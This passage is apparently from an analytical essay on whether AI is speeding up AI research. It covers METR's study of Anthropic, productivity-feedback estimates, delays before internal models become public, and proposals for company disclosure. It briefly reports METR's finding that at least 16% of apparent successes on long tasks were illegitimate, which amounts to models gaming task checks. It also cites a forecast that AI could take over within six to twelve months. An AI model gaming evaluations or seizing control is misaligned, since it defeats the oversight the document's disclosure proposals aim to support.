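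Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model in February 2025, when AI gave researchers little measurable help. If Opus 4.8 made researchers four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) − 1). Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough, even using a survey figure they considered very likely too high.

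But 9% is an average. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has probably been growing. OpenAI, for example, reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a gap that large would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive by then. If AI had made research four times as productive, the feedback would have to strengthen by a factor of less than two. Estimates of how far away a self-sustaining acceleration is therefore depend mostly on how much one trusts the survey. Naam adds that forecasters have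 repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

METR's November study of Anthropic is later and better informed than any of these, and it found a roughly twofold acceleration. Infobae reports that METR puts the true speedup between 1.3 and 3 times and guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. People still directed most of the research and used AI as an assistant. They told METR that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. If about half of the work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, research overall would be about 1.8 times as fast.

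*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay that an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, describes critics' two main objections. The first is that outsiders can't check the result because of Anthropic's redactions. The second is that the company's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models are improving. METR's finding about training doesn't fully answer the second objection, because Anthropic also needs chips for experiments and for running its AI assistants.

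The study also doesn't establish that m is below 1. Cunningham, who works at METR, asks whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding staff and chips, but Anthropic is adding both. METR may have measured a single speedup that will level off. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in this conclusion. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

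More than 20 researchers had warned of such an acceleration in September, in a paper on what would happen if automating AI research triggered an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the Israeli news site Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים*, they think one organisation could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They also warn that the chance to act may disappear once an explosion begins. The paper shows that senior people at competing companies take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't measure how likely an explosion is.

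### Systems that outsiders haven't seen

People outside the companies usually learn about new systems late, whether or not progress is accelerating.

| System | Milestone inside the company | First public news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Beats Fan Hui, 9 October 2015 | 27 January 2016 | 110 days |
| GPT-4 | Finishes training, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Finishes training, July 2026 | METR's report, 5 November 2026 | 3 to 4 months |

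ChatGPT astonished much of the public when OpenAI released it in November 2022, but the company already had a considerably better model, GPT-4, which it had not yet released. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 was already the oldest of Anthropic's three recent unreleased models by the time METR's report appeared.

METR also estimated the gap between public and internal models across companies. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarises METR's report on mid-February to mid-March 2026, the best public models could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success, while METR thought the best internal models could probably manage tasks of three to four hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the internal models were about four to six months ahead. This estimate is rough, because METR also found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks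 longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

A company can announce results without releasing the system behind them. OpenAI's claim about the Millennium Prize problem came from an unreleased model, and in October 2026 the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model. Many included proofs that a computer can check, so outsiders had good evidence of the model's mathematical ability, but they could not test how well it wrote software or did AI research.

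Even released models can improve without most people noticing. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) describes a report that OpenAI's improvements no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions earlier models could already answer. The largest gains that year were in AI coding tools, which few journalists or politicians use.

The reaction to METR's November report suggests that close observers can be surprised too. Todd had concluded from public evidence, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI made AI researchers noticeably more productive but had probably not caused a large acceleration. thezvi says that even METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi adds that Christiano, long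 the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Private data from one company, rather than public evidence, prompted this wave of revised forecasts.

### What companies could disclose

The simplest useful disclosure would be the score of a company's best internal model on a fixed set of tests, with the date the model finished training. DeepMind could have published AlphaGo's rating every month in the winter of 2015–16 without explaining how the program worked. Anyone judging Lee Sedol's chances would then have known how much AlphaGo had improved since playing Fan Hui.

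Test scores measure how fast AI is improving but not why. To find out why, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI assistants, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show whether a shortage of chips is likely to stop the feedback.

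Companies have a reason to keep some of this secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says a full account of what drives the speedup could help others go faster too, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, but a much weaker one for hiding overall scores and dates. Independent auditors could examine the methods in private. The paper by Hinton, Bengio and others recommends placing such auditors inside the companies and making reporting on AI research compulsory.

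The reports would also have to be frequent. With a delay of 110 days, like the one before DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui, less than one doubling would go unreported at the start of the 0.7 example, but about seven would by the thirteenth month.
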